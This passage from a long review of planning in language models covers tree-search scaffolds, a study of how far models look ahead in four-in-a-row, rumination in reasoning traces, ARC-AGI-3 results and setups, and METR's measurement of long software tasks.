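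Wang and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can do this, and call it offline planning. They object that the resulting agent cannot revise its early choices when it acts. Their results suggest that this limitation may matter little in practice. They tested agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text commands and where a plausible action can make the goal unreachable. ReAct, which proposes one action at a time, completed 61.3% of the tasks. Adding Monte Carlo tree search raised this to 73.5%, and FLARE, which also replans after each action, reached 77.8%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4%. The last two results differ by less than one task out of 200.

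Learned values may be wrong in situations unlike those in training, where a planner with an accurate model of the environment can work out the consequences afresh. Training can also cause other problems. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang et al., 2026) shows that policy gradient, a common training method, makes a model's solutions less varied, and that Q-learning preserves variety but can learn biased values if the rewards are badly designed.

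### From Tree of Thoughts to FLARE

FLARE belongs to a line of search scaffolds, including Tree of Thoughts, that began in 2023, before reasoning models. A well-known test of Tree of Thoughts was the Game of 24, in which the player makes 24 from four numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model generates three possible next steps at a time and rates each result as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Adding 4 and 9, for example, leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24. Subtracting 9 from 13 leaves 4, 4 and 10, which can, since (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. In the original experiments by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 4% of such puzzles with a chain of thought and 74% with Tree of Thoughts.

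Reasoning via Planning (RAP) added Monte Carlo tree search and had the language model also predict the state each action would lead to. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) extended this to agents, which could use feedback from their environment. These methods have much in common with beam search. *LATTS* (2025) treats ordinary beam search as lookahead search with no further steps simulated, and likens lookahead search to Monte Carlo tree search without its random exploration.

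Wang and colleagues present FLARE more as a conceptual contribution than as a new algorithm, and the older scaffolds came fairly close to its scores. On CWQ, chain of thought scored 38.8%, Tree of Thoughts 64.3%, RAP 68.2% and LATS 70.3%. FLARE scored 73.6% in one graph-walking system and 78.8% in the other, which had scored 75.0% with its own method.

### Search around reasoning models

GPT-4's gain in the Game of 24 came from adding search to a model that hardly searched by itself. A reasoning model can already try alternatives in its chain of thought, so a search scaffold might add little. The scaffold also uses many more tokens, which the model could instead spend on further reasoning.

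*HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) tested several scaffolds on models with reasoning switched on. The tasks were to plan trips and shopping under constraints such as a budget, and a plan passed only if it met every constraint. One itinerary scored 93.8% on the individual constraints but failed because it included the same attraction twice.

| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
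| ReAct | 28.6% | 28.2% |
| Reflexion | 36.7% | 34.2% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 36.1% | 33.1% |
| RAP | 40.0% | 32.9% |
| LATS | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| FLARE | 36.7% | 31.7% |
| HyperMCTS | 47.3% | 36.9% |

All the scaffolds did better than ReAct, though extra computation may explain some of the gain. Reflexion, which has no search tree and revises its attempts in response to feedback, is a more informative baseline. FLARE tied with it on one model and did worse on the other. Only HyperMCTS, Xiao and colleagues' own method, clearly beat Reflexion on both. HyperMCTS shares results between branches that make the same choices in a different order, such as booking the same flight and hotel, and it needed fewer model calls and tokens than the other Monte Carlo methods.

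*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) comes closer to a comparison at equal compute, though only for beam search. It covers eight open models, tested on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Widening the beam made no difference or reduced accuracy, even in reasoning models. For QwQ-32B, a beam of eight used about 107,000 tokens per question, and majority voting, which takes the most common answer from eight separate attempts made from the start, used 106,000. On one set of mathematics problems, beam search scored 60.0% and voting 86.7%. On the science questions, beam search was slightly ahead, by 68.2% to 66.7%. The beam ranked partial answers by the probability the model assigned them, which is the kind of local score that Wang and colleagues warn about. But majority voting, which did better on the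 mathematics problems, doesn't look ahead across branches either.

Search has a clearer advantage when something outside the model can judge the attempts, as in Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) used a tree search that chose at each point whether to write a new program or improve an existing one, based on test results. With the same budget, this did better than both repeated attempts and standard Monte Carlo tree search. However, the models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are not reasoning models.

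Without good feedback, a larger search may not help. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) names heavy computation and unreliable scoring as the two main obstacles, and *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) reports that existing methods can get worse with larger budgets, including on the Game of 24. Small budgets are also a problem, because Monte Carlo tree search needs many simulations before its value estimates become informative. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested one such method with Llama 3.1 8B. With 3,000 tokens per mathematics problem, it produced no answer to 74% of the problems. With 10,000 tokens, this fell to 31%.

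Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, found another source of waste. Identical moves in a board game are easy to recognise, but a language model can phrase the same idea in many ways. The selection formula counts each wording as a separate branch and gives it a new bonus for being unexplored. In one example, the search had already tried a substitution eight times, yet it treated a rewording of it as no more familiar than a different approach. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting, that if every bad option comes in m equivalent versions, the effort spent exploring them eventually becomes m times as great. They then used the model's activations to estimate how familiar each idea was, so that similar branches shared a count. With no other change to the trained models, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.79 percentage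 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.71 for Qwen3-4B.

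## Four-in-a-row: how far models look ahead

Search scaffolds look ahead for a model. Without one, a model playing a board game has to look ahead itself, and if it reasons in writing, researchers can read which moves it considered. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Sixing Chen and colleagues at New York University and the company Generality did this for thousands of turns of a simple game. The models often wrote out moves and countermoves, but they mostly chose as if they had looked only one move ahead.

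### The game and the tournament

In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns. The first to get four in a line, in any direction, wins. Pieces don't drop to the bottom as they do in Connect Four, so a player can use any empty square. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used the game to study people because it is easy to learn but has about 12 million billion possible positions. It also suits tests of language models, which have probably seen far less of it in training than of chess.

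Chen and colleagues had 27 models play four games against each of the others, 1,404 games in all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google provide only summaries of their leading models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, including DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen3 models, and GPT-OSS 120B at two levels of reasoning effort. These 14 models produced 9,696 reasoning traces, one per turn.

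GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree. Depth counts single moves by either player, so if a model wrote that it could play on one square and the opponent might answer on another, the first move went in at depth 1 and the reply at depth 2. GPT-5 had to leave out squares that the model mentioned only to describe the board. A person converted 140 traces by hand. Three quarters of GPT-5's trees matched the handmade ones exactly, and the maximum depth matched in 98.6% of cases.

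### Two ways to choose from the same tree

A model can write down a countermove without using it to choose its move. To test whether deeper moves influenced the choice, Chen and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a move from a tree. All the rules score a position with the same kind of formula, which counts the player's unblocked pairs, threes and fours, adds a bonus for pieces near the centre, and subtracts the opponent's total for the same features. They fitted the formula's weights to each model's play.

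Here is a small tree, with scores from an illustration by van Opheusden and colleagues. The player is considering moves A and B, and has thought about three replies to A.

- Move A: 2.3
  - First reply: 0.3
  - Second reply: 4.8
  - Third reply: 5.2
- Move B: 1.8

The myopic rule looks only at the positions right after the player's own move. It compares 2.3 with 1.8 and chooses A.

Minimax backup is value backup for a game with an opponent. It assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player, so A is worth min(0.3, 4.8, 5.2) = 0.3. B has no replies in the tree and keeps its score of 1.8, so minimax chooses B. In a deeper tree, minimax works from the leaves back to the root, taking the highest value on the player's turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

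The researchers turned these values into probabilities:

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B)).

The myopic rule gives A a probability of 62%, and minimax gives it 18%. If the model plays A, the myopic rule predicted the move better. Over many turns, the rule that gives higher probabilities to the moves the model made better describes how it chooses.

A third rule mixes the two, valuing A at (1 − γ) × 2.3 + γ × 0.3, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. It matches the myopic rule at γ = 0 and minimax at γ = 1. In this tree, the choice switches from A to B when γ passes 0.25. Fitting γ to a model's moves therefore shows how much weight the model gives to deeper positions.

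### Wide, shallow trees

The trees' maximum depth averaged 1.78 moves, ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 across models. A typical trace thus went no further than the opponent's first reply. Van Opheusden and colleagues had estimated a depth of 4 to 6 for people playing the same game.

Models that wrote larger trees won more often, and GPT-OSS 120B did better at high effort than at medium. The benefit seems to come from breadth, the number of first moves a model considers. When Chen and colleagues predicted win rates from breadth and depth together, only breadth helped. But breadth and depth tend to rise together, and with only 14 entrants the estimate for depth is too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

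The myopic rule fitted better than minimax for all 13 entrants with enough data. When only one rule predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule on 1,236 turns and minimax on 512. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. With a more general scoring formula that doesn't assume which patterns matter, the myopic rule still fitted better, but γ was between 0.21 and 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and both versions of GPT-OSS. These models may therefore give deeper positions some weight.

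The comparison puts minimax at somewhat of a disadvantage because the trees are so incomplete. The 140 hand-checked traces contain about 800 first moves and fewer than 200 replies, so most first moves have no reply. Minimax then compares moves whose drawbacks the model has explored with moves whose drawbacks it hasn't. In the small tree, B keeps its value of 1.8 only because the model hasn't searched for a good reply to it. If models write most about the moves they are most likely to play, minimax will lower the scores of those moves and predict badly. However, a model running a proper minimax search would have explored the replies to B too.

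### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A good fit doesn't show that the written reasoning affected the move. The model might have chosen the move before writing the reasoning, as some models do with easy multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues therefore took traces from three of the models, deleted selected paragraphs, and had each model choose a move immediately from what was left. Claude Opus 4.7 had labelled each paragraph by the first move it discussed and how far ahead it looked.

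| Deleted from the trace | Turns on which the move changed, for each model |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and the discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The final decision and the longest discussion of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| As in the second row, but with paragraphs restored if they simulate only the model's own first move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
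| As in the fourth row, but with deeper paragraphs restored too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The discussion of the chosen move clearly matters, and its shallow part has nearly the same effect as the whole. Chen and colleagues conclude that the deeper lookahead has negligible influence.

However, a shallow paragraph can contain a verdict, such as that a move looks strong, which the model may have reached by looking deeper a few paragraphs earlier. Restoring the shallow paragraphs would then restore the result of the deeper search. The test shows that a model can do without the deeper paragraphs once it has the rest of the discussion, but they may still have helped it reach the verdicts in that discussion. The fitted rules don't depend on how the model phrased its verdicts, so the two tests have different weaknesses, and both suggest that models base their choices on shallow search.

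### Why this is still search

A model that considers several moves and compares the positions they lead to is searching, even if only one move deep. This search also affects what the model plays, since removing the discussion of the chosen move changed the decision on a third or more of the turns. A model that didn't search would play the first move it came up with, and considering more moves would not help it.

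Looking one move ahead can work well if the score is good. Suppose the opponent has three in a row with an open end. A score that treats this as very dangerous will favour blocking it, even though the model never simulates the losing move. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats relative to their own won more games. The theoretical case against greedy choice also depends on the score missing what comes later. Looking one move ahead is more likely to fail when the danger is further off, such as when a quiet move will let the opponent create two threats at once and the player can block only one.

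Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why models would write out deeper moves without using them. Attention may be poor at collecting values scattered over a long text and passing them back up the tree. Ignoring distant positions may also be sensible if the model's representation of the board becomes less reliable with every imagined move. Useless deliberation can also persist because nothing penalises it. The first problem can be overcome, since Schultz and colleagues trained a transformer to pass values back up a written tree.

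### Comparing models with people

Van Opheusden and colleagues got the human figure of 4 to 6 moves by fitting a search program to players' moves and measuring how far ahead the program looked. They caution that players plan the later moves only loosely. The program also often keeps searching after its decision is settled, and adding a rule for stopping early lowers the depth estimates. The players' own accounts suggested lower numbers too. In contrast, Chen and colleagues counted only what a model wrote down. For a fairer comparison, researchers would have to infer the models' depth from their moves alone, as they did for people.

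The original results give mixed support to Chen and colleagues' further claim that human skill in this game rests mainly on deeper search. Over five sessions, 30 people improved by about 90 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. In another experiment, people with more time per move looked further ahead but didn't play any better.

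People look further ahead than models in some games, but not in all. In some guessing games, the best choice depends on what the other players will choose, which depends on what they expect of everyone else. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models went through nearly three rounds of this reasoning and people fewer than two. It also warns that a right choice alone doesn't show how many rounds a player went through, since players can arrive at it in other ways.

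### Lookahead that leaves no text

Chen and colleagues' trees leave out anything a model works out without writing it down. This could be a lot, given GPT-6 Astra's results on chess puzzles without written reasoning.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes something like unwritten search in a model designed to reason through its activations. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another for good. It was 34% more accurate on these questions than on the rest. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, so the model seems to have been correcting a superficial first guess. This shows that a network can revise its choice without text, but not that the models in the tournament do so, since they were not built this way.

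Tic-tac-toe provides evidence against lookahead. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, by rewarding them for choosing moves that a complete search had found to be best. After training, the models chose a best move up to 76% of the time. Their networks contained clear signs of whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, but only weak signs of forks (positions with two threats at once). When the board was rotated or mirrored, the models chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. A player that worked out the consequences of its moves would have less reason to change its choice, though some positions have several equally good moves. The models apparently did not learn to search, even though they were trained on the results of a search.

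Nearly all the models in the four-in-a-row tournament date from 2025, and newer evidence on games is less direct. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (August 2026) reported that leading models still fell short of perfect play in simple two-player games with no hidden information. *GENSTRAT* (2026) offers some evidence that written lookahead is useful. A language model rated the planning in 10,740 moves from 0 (myopic) to 3 (several linked "if this, then that" steps). Each extra point was associated with a gain that was 0.93 chips larger in games where timing matters than in other games. This is only a correlation, but it would be surprising if models always ignored what they wrote about later turns.

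### Nesting and forward chaining

Most problems have no board on which to plot a model's reasoning, so researchers have looked for more general patterns. For *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 171,485 reasoning traces from 17 models and had GPT-4.1 mark where each trace showed any of 28 elements of reasoning. They also recorded 54 traces from people thinking aloud as they solved problems. They conclude that people nest ideas within larger ones and monitor their own progress, while models rely on shallow forward chaining, working step by step from the known facts toward the goal.

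The difference shows in a puzzle about whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. One person explained in 166 tokens that they can't, because the removed corners have the same colour and every domino covers one black and one white square. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 7,632 tokens. It first listed the squares on the diagonal and wrongly gave them alternating colours. Later it considered that the corners might have the same colour, but it ended up arguing that the task was impossible even though the numbers of black and white squares were equal.

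The direct comparison with people uses only 30 hand-annotated traces, far fewer than the total of 171,485. Self-awareness, such as noting what one doesn't know, was strongly present in 49% of the human traces and 19% of the models'. For abstraction, the figures were 54% and 36%. But the models did more backward chaining, which means starting from the goal and working out what it requires. This suggests that they don't only reason forward. The people also had to say their thoughts aloud and may have left out many steps. Of the full set of traces, 18,000 are edited examples from an image dataset, so they don't show how a model reasons by itself.

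The large sample is more useful for comparing models across problems. Models used fewer kinds of reasoning on open-ended problems, such as dilemmas and design tasks, than on well-defined ones, although successful answers to open-ended problems tended to use more. Kargupta and colleagues then gave models prompts that described the structure of successful traces. These prompts raised the accuracy of two of the stronger models on dilemmas to 1.6 times its earlier level. Weaker models often got worse, and every model's accuracy on design problems fell to zero. The stronger models could evidently use some of these reasoning patterns when prompted to, but didn't do so on their own.

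### Returning to the same ideas

The annotators also noticed that models kept rechecking claims and paths they had already explored. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) had studied this behavior in detail and called it rumination. It found that R1 usually restates the problem, breaks it down and reaches a first answer, then reconsiders that answer in one or more further cycles before committing to a final one.

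One problem is to count the ways eight people can sit around a table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. R1 first treated the three as a block. This leaves six units, which can be arranged in 5! = 120 ways, and the three can sit in 3! = 6 orders within the block, which gives the correct total of 720. In the next cycle, R1 fixed Pierre's seat and got 2 × 120 = 240, which counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle. It returned to 240 in cycle 13, had still not settled on an answer, and had arrived at 480 by cycle 20.

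R1 often went back to a branch it had already explored without settling what was wrong with it, whereas a search program keeps a record of the branches it has finished. Marjanović and colleagues compare these repeated visits to taking a majority vote among separate attempts. But such a vote works best when the attempts differ, and R1 sometimes repeated itself word for word, more often on harder problems. For each problem, R1 did best at a certain length of reasoning, and longer attempts were less accurate. *ReJump* (2025) measures such behaviour more generally by recording a tree of partial solutions and, separately, the order in which the model visits them.

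Not all reasoning models ruminate. Qwen3 goes through cycles much like R1's, but GPT-OSS's reasoning is shorter, more direct and mostly free of them. R1's habits may come partly from the selected and corrected examples in its training.

Backtracking seems to be more useful at some points in a model's reasoning than at others. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 traces that the small model Qwen3-8B wrote on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Isolated early corrections were often part of successful solutions, while unsuccessful attempts more often had late clusters of serious reversals. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests how well eight models find the best explanation for a set of observations, likewise found more backtracking and hedging around the middle of wrong answers. The wrong answers also contained more unresolved contradictions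 from the first steps, so the later backtracking may often be a symptom of earlier problems.

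## ARC-AGI-3: planning when the rules are unknown

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games that a model must play without being told the rules or the goal. In four-in-a-row, by contrast, the model knows the legal moves and what counts as a win, and in Blocksworld the prompt states the effects of every action. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced the benchmark in March 2026 in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*. The best models at the time scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models.

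### Acting to find out

A solver can plan a whole route before its first move if it knows the rules. Otherwise, it has to act to learn what its actions do, so an action can be worth taking just for the information. Suppose a block stops when the player pushes it against a grey square. Grey squares may be walls, or they may only let blocks of another colour through. Pushing a block of another colour against the same square would help show which, and could be worth doing even if it takes the player further from the exit.

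The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), names four abilities that the games are meant to test: exploration to gather information, modelling to turn it into rules that predict what will happen next, goal-setting to work out what winning might look like, and planning to get there. Mistakes at one stage carry into later ones, so a plan can be correct under the player's idea of the rules and still fail because that idea is wrong.

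### A game of levers

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't matter. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and relied on basic ideas like objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules from earlier ones.

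One of the public games is called s5i5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* prints some of the notes that Astra wrote while playing it, which show roughly how a game goes:

1. The player clicks on various cells and finds that some are controls. One lengthens the piece with colour 14, another shortens the piece with colour 9, and a third rotates something.
2. It records where the controls are, for example "14+=(59,11)".
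3. It records the current situation. By level 8, Astra's notes gave the level, the position of a rotating hub and the lengths of the pieces.
4. It writes a plan. One of Astra's was to extend colour 8 to length 3, retract colour 10 to length 2, and then shorten colour 8 to length 1.
5. It clicks the controls in that order and looks at the new picture.

The plan lengthens a piece and later shortens it again. A greedy player would have little reason to do this, or to take apart a half-correct tower. Astra evidently fixed a sequence of steps in advance, but the notes don't show whether it compared that sequence with others.

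### Counting actions

Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what ARC Prize means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. The baseline for a level, h, is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An earlier version used the second-best player's count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave luck too much influence, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice made the lowest count impossible to achieve.

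A model that completes a level in a actions scores

S = (h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above 1. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25%, and taking ten times as many would earn 1%. In practice, the test stops a model at five times the human count. Later levels weigh more, so the score for a game with five levels is

E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + 3·S₃ + 4·S₄ + 5·S₅) / 15.

A model that matches the baseline on level 1, needs twice as many actions on level 2 and gets stuck on level 3 scores (1 + 0.5) / 15, or 10%. A model that finished only the tutorial of every game at the human pace would score 6.7%, so one that scores under 1% rarely does even that.

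The score counts only actions taken in the game. A model can simulate a thousand moves in its reasoning without penalty, but every experimental key press lowers its score, which gives planning an advantage over trial and error. A perfect score is also well above a typical person's score. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

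### From under 1% to 100%

The table gives scores on 55 hidden games. The newest standard-setup figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that the foundation released on 4 December, and the rest come from ARC Prize's own reports.

| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
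| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gave Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup as 79% in mid-November. Fable leads on that setup, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the adapted ones, so which model plays better depends on the setup.

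GPT-6 Astra already needed few actions. With the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

Other models remained far behind. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Grok 4.7 at 10% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.6%. Inkling had scored 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did only slightly better there, at 83.9%, but scored 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. The ability to infer a rule from given examples is evidently not enough for ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to produce the examples itself.

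### What the two setups keep

Both setups send the model a picture of the game as text and ask for an action. The standard prompt is short and begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model has no tools. Its visible reply carries over to the next turn, so it can leave itself notes, but its private reasoning is not kept. In the version OpenAI examined in July, the software deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so about 40 pictures would reach that limit.

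The other setup, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning from one action to the next. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. ARC Prize's description of the setup includes no code interpreter or search program.

In Tree of Thoughts and FLARE, software outside the model compares the branches. The Provider Adapter does not compare branches, so the roughly 30 points that GPT-6.2 Astra gains from it cannot come from outside search. The adapter keeps what the model learned from its own exploration, such as what a key does, which explanation has already failed, and how much of a plan remains. With the standard setup, the model has to work out again anything it left out of its notes. GPT-5 had a similar problem when it had to choose each 8-puzzle move separately.

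Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort fit this account.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra reasoning helps greatly on the standard setup, as expected if the model has to work out the situation again at every turn, but it makes almost no difference with the adapter. Oddly, Astra did twice as well on the standard setup with no private reasoning as with a little, perhaps because it wrote more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the software kept. Retained reasoning seems to be only part of the adapter's benefit. With effort set to "none" (bottom row), there should be little private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still raised the score by over 60 points, so keeping a usable record of the game must matter a great deal.

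ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. OpenAI replies that it trains and sells its models with their reasoning retained. The adapter seems the better test of whether a model can plan in an unfamiliar game. The standard setup also requires the model to recognise what will be worth remembering.

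### Where models go wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models, which both scored under half a percent. OpenAI followed this up by reading attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent a long time on each action and made little progress. OpenAI traced much of its confusion to lost state, since Sol could see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans and insights behind them. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol completed all six levels of a public game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup.

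ARC Prize found that once a leading model "understands" a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. The main obstacle therefore seems to be discovering the rules, with looking ahead comparatively easy once the model knows them. But most of these games take people only a few minutes, and even the sixth level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence about how models would cope with a game that had unknown rules and also required deep search.

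### Writing the rules down as a program

Some scaffolds make learning the rules and planning with them separate steps. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a system called Schema in which the model first decides what the objects in the picture are, then writes the game's rules as a program. Schema tests the program against the record of past moves. If the program's predictions are wrong, the model revises the rules. Otherwise, it uses the program to plan before acting in the game.

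On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the standard setup, 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, and 95.4% with Schema. Schema reran, at a higher reasoning effort, any game that scored below 80% and kept the better result, which raised the last figure somewhat. Even so, most of Sol's improvement was the rise from 38.3% to 95.4%, after its memory had been restored. With Schema, the lookahead can take place in ordinary code, as it does when a model translates a puzzle into PDDL for a classical planner. But here the model gets no description to translate, so it has to find the rules by experiment.

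GPT-6 Astra did something similar when ARC Prize let it write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, it began with a program for navigating the maze. It added a second for combat and a third when patrols started to move, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

A scaffold can also be too closely fitted to the games its designers have seen. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a scaffold built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize took this as a reason to keep such systems off its official leaderboard. The 97.1% score also shows that even in March a model could read the pictures and choose good actions when the scaffold suited the game.

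### General ability or a familiar kind of test

Scores rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months, fast enough to raise the suspicion that companies trained their models for this type of game. A company could use the format of the 25 public games to generate thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it. During a test on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colours that the numbers stood for, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned the benchmark.

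The foundation's competition shows how much preparation for the format can raise scores. Entrants had to run open models on limited hardware without internet access, and Tufa Labs won with 72.6%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed open model on a single graphics card. The entry's agents test guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder did not train on any games from the test but designed the whole procedure for this kind of game.

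Several facts make memorisation an unlikely explanation, however. The scores in the first table come from hidden games that the designers made harder than the public ones, with mostly different mechanics. Training on similar games could teach a model to try each control, note what changes and look for a goal, but the model would still have to discover each game's rules and plan around them. Part of the rise also reflects better measurement, since Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled without any change to the model. OpenAI also reports that Sol succeeded outside ARC-AGI-3, beating a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended, though the model may well have known the first game in the series.

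Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he accepted that Astra builds them and called this vindicating, but he considers the robustness of this ability the key unknown. ARC Prize doesn't treat Astra's score as proof of general intelligence either, because every game has fixed rules, a definite goal and no element of chance.

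The evidence suggests that models can learn the rules of small, deterministic worlds and plan within them, though practice on similar games has probably improved this ability. It is harder to tell how far the ability extends, because the best models have now saturated the test. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require models to come up with new ideas as well as discover existing rules.

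## Software and office tasks that take people hours or days

The games in ARC-AGI-3 take people minutes, and each has one goal and a few controls. A day of programming work has many parts, and a programmer may not discover a bad decision until hours later. The best models now often finish such work, but this doesn't show that they plan it, because a long job can consist of many small steps that each follow from the last.

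### One job through the loop

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a software task an agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes a task that takes a human expert about eight hours. The agent gets a Python program that tests trading strategies on past prices and must make it 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor, without changing what the program does.

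The agent is a language model in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and a command, the scaffold runs the command, and the output becomes part of the text for the next round. A run might go like this:

1. The agent reads the goal, which has two conditions: 30 times the speed, and the same results.
2. It measures the program, which takes 300 seconds: 270 to match orders, 20 to load prices and 10 to write a report.
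3. It divides the job. The obvious first move is to rewrite the slowest part. But even if matching took no time at all, the other 30 seconds would remain, and the program would be only 10 times faster. The whole program has to run in 10 seconds, so the plan must cover loading and reporting too.
4. It writes new code for matching and runs the tests.
5. It observes that the code is fast but that three trades have changed, because it stored prices with too few digits.
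6. It revises the code to use full precision, checks that the program can still meet the 10-second target, and moves on to loading.

The agent uses top-level reasoning in steps 3 and 6, where it chooses the subproblems and decides what a failed test means for the goal. Step 3 also contains the only real lookahead, a short calculation that could save hours. The agent can delegate the rest of the work. A second copy of the model could write the matching code and return only the result, and the tests can check the code.

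Eight hours of commands and output may be more text than a model can take in at once. The scaffold then replaces older material with a summary, as it did in ARC-AGI-3. The code remains on disk, but the summary has to keep both conditions of the goal, the 10-second target, the list of finished parts and the reason for using full precision. Without that reason, the agent may later notice that full precision is slower and lower it again. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a similar example of a typical long task, debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

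### Measuring tasks in human time

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. In one of the shortest, the agent picks out a particular type of file from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data takes 56 minutes. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 21 tasks, they estimated the time themselves.

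They then ran each agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its results:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β.

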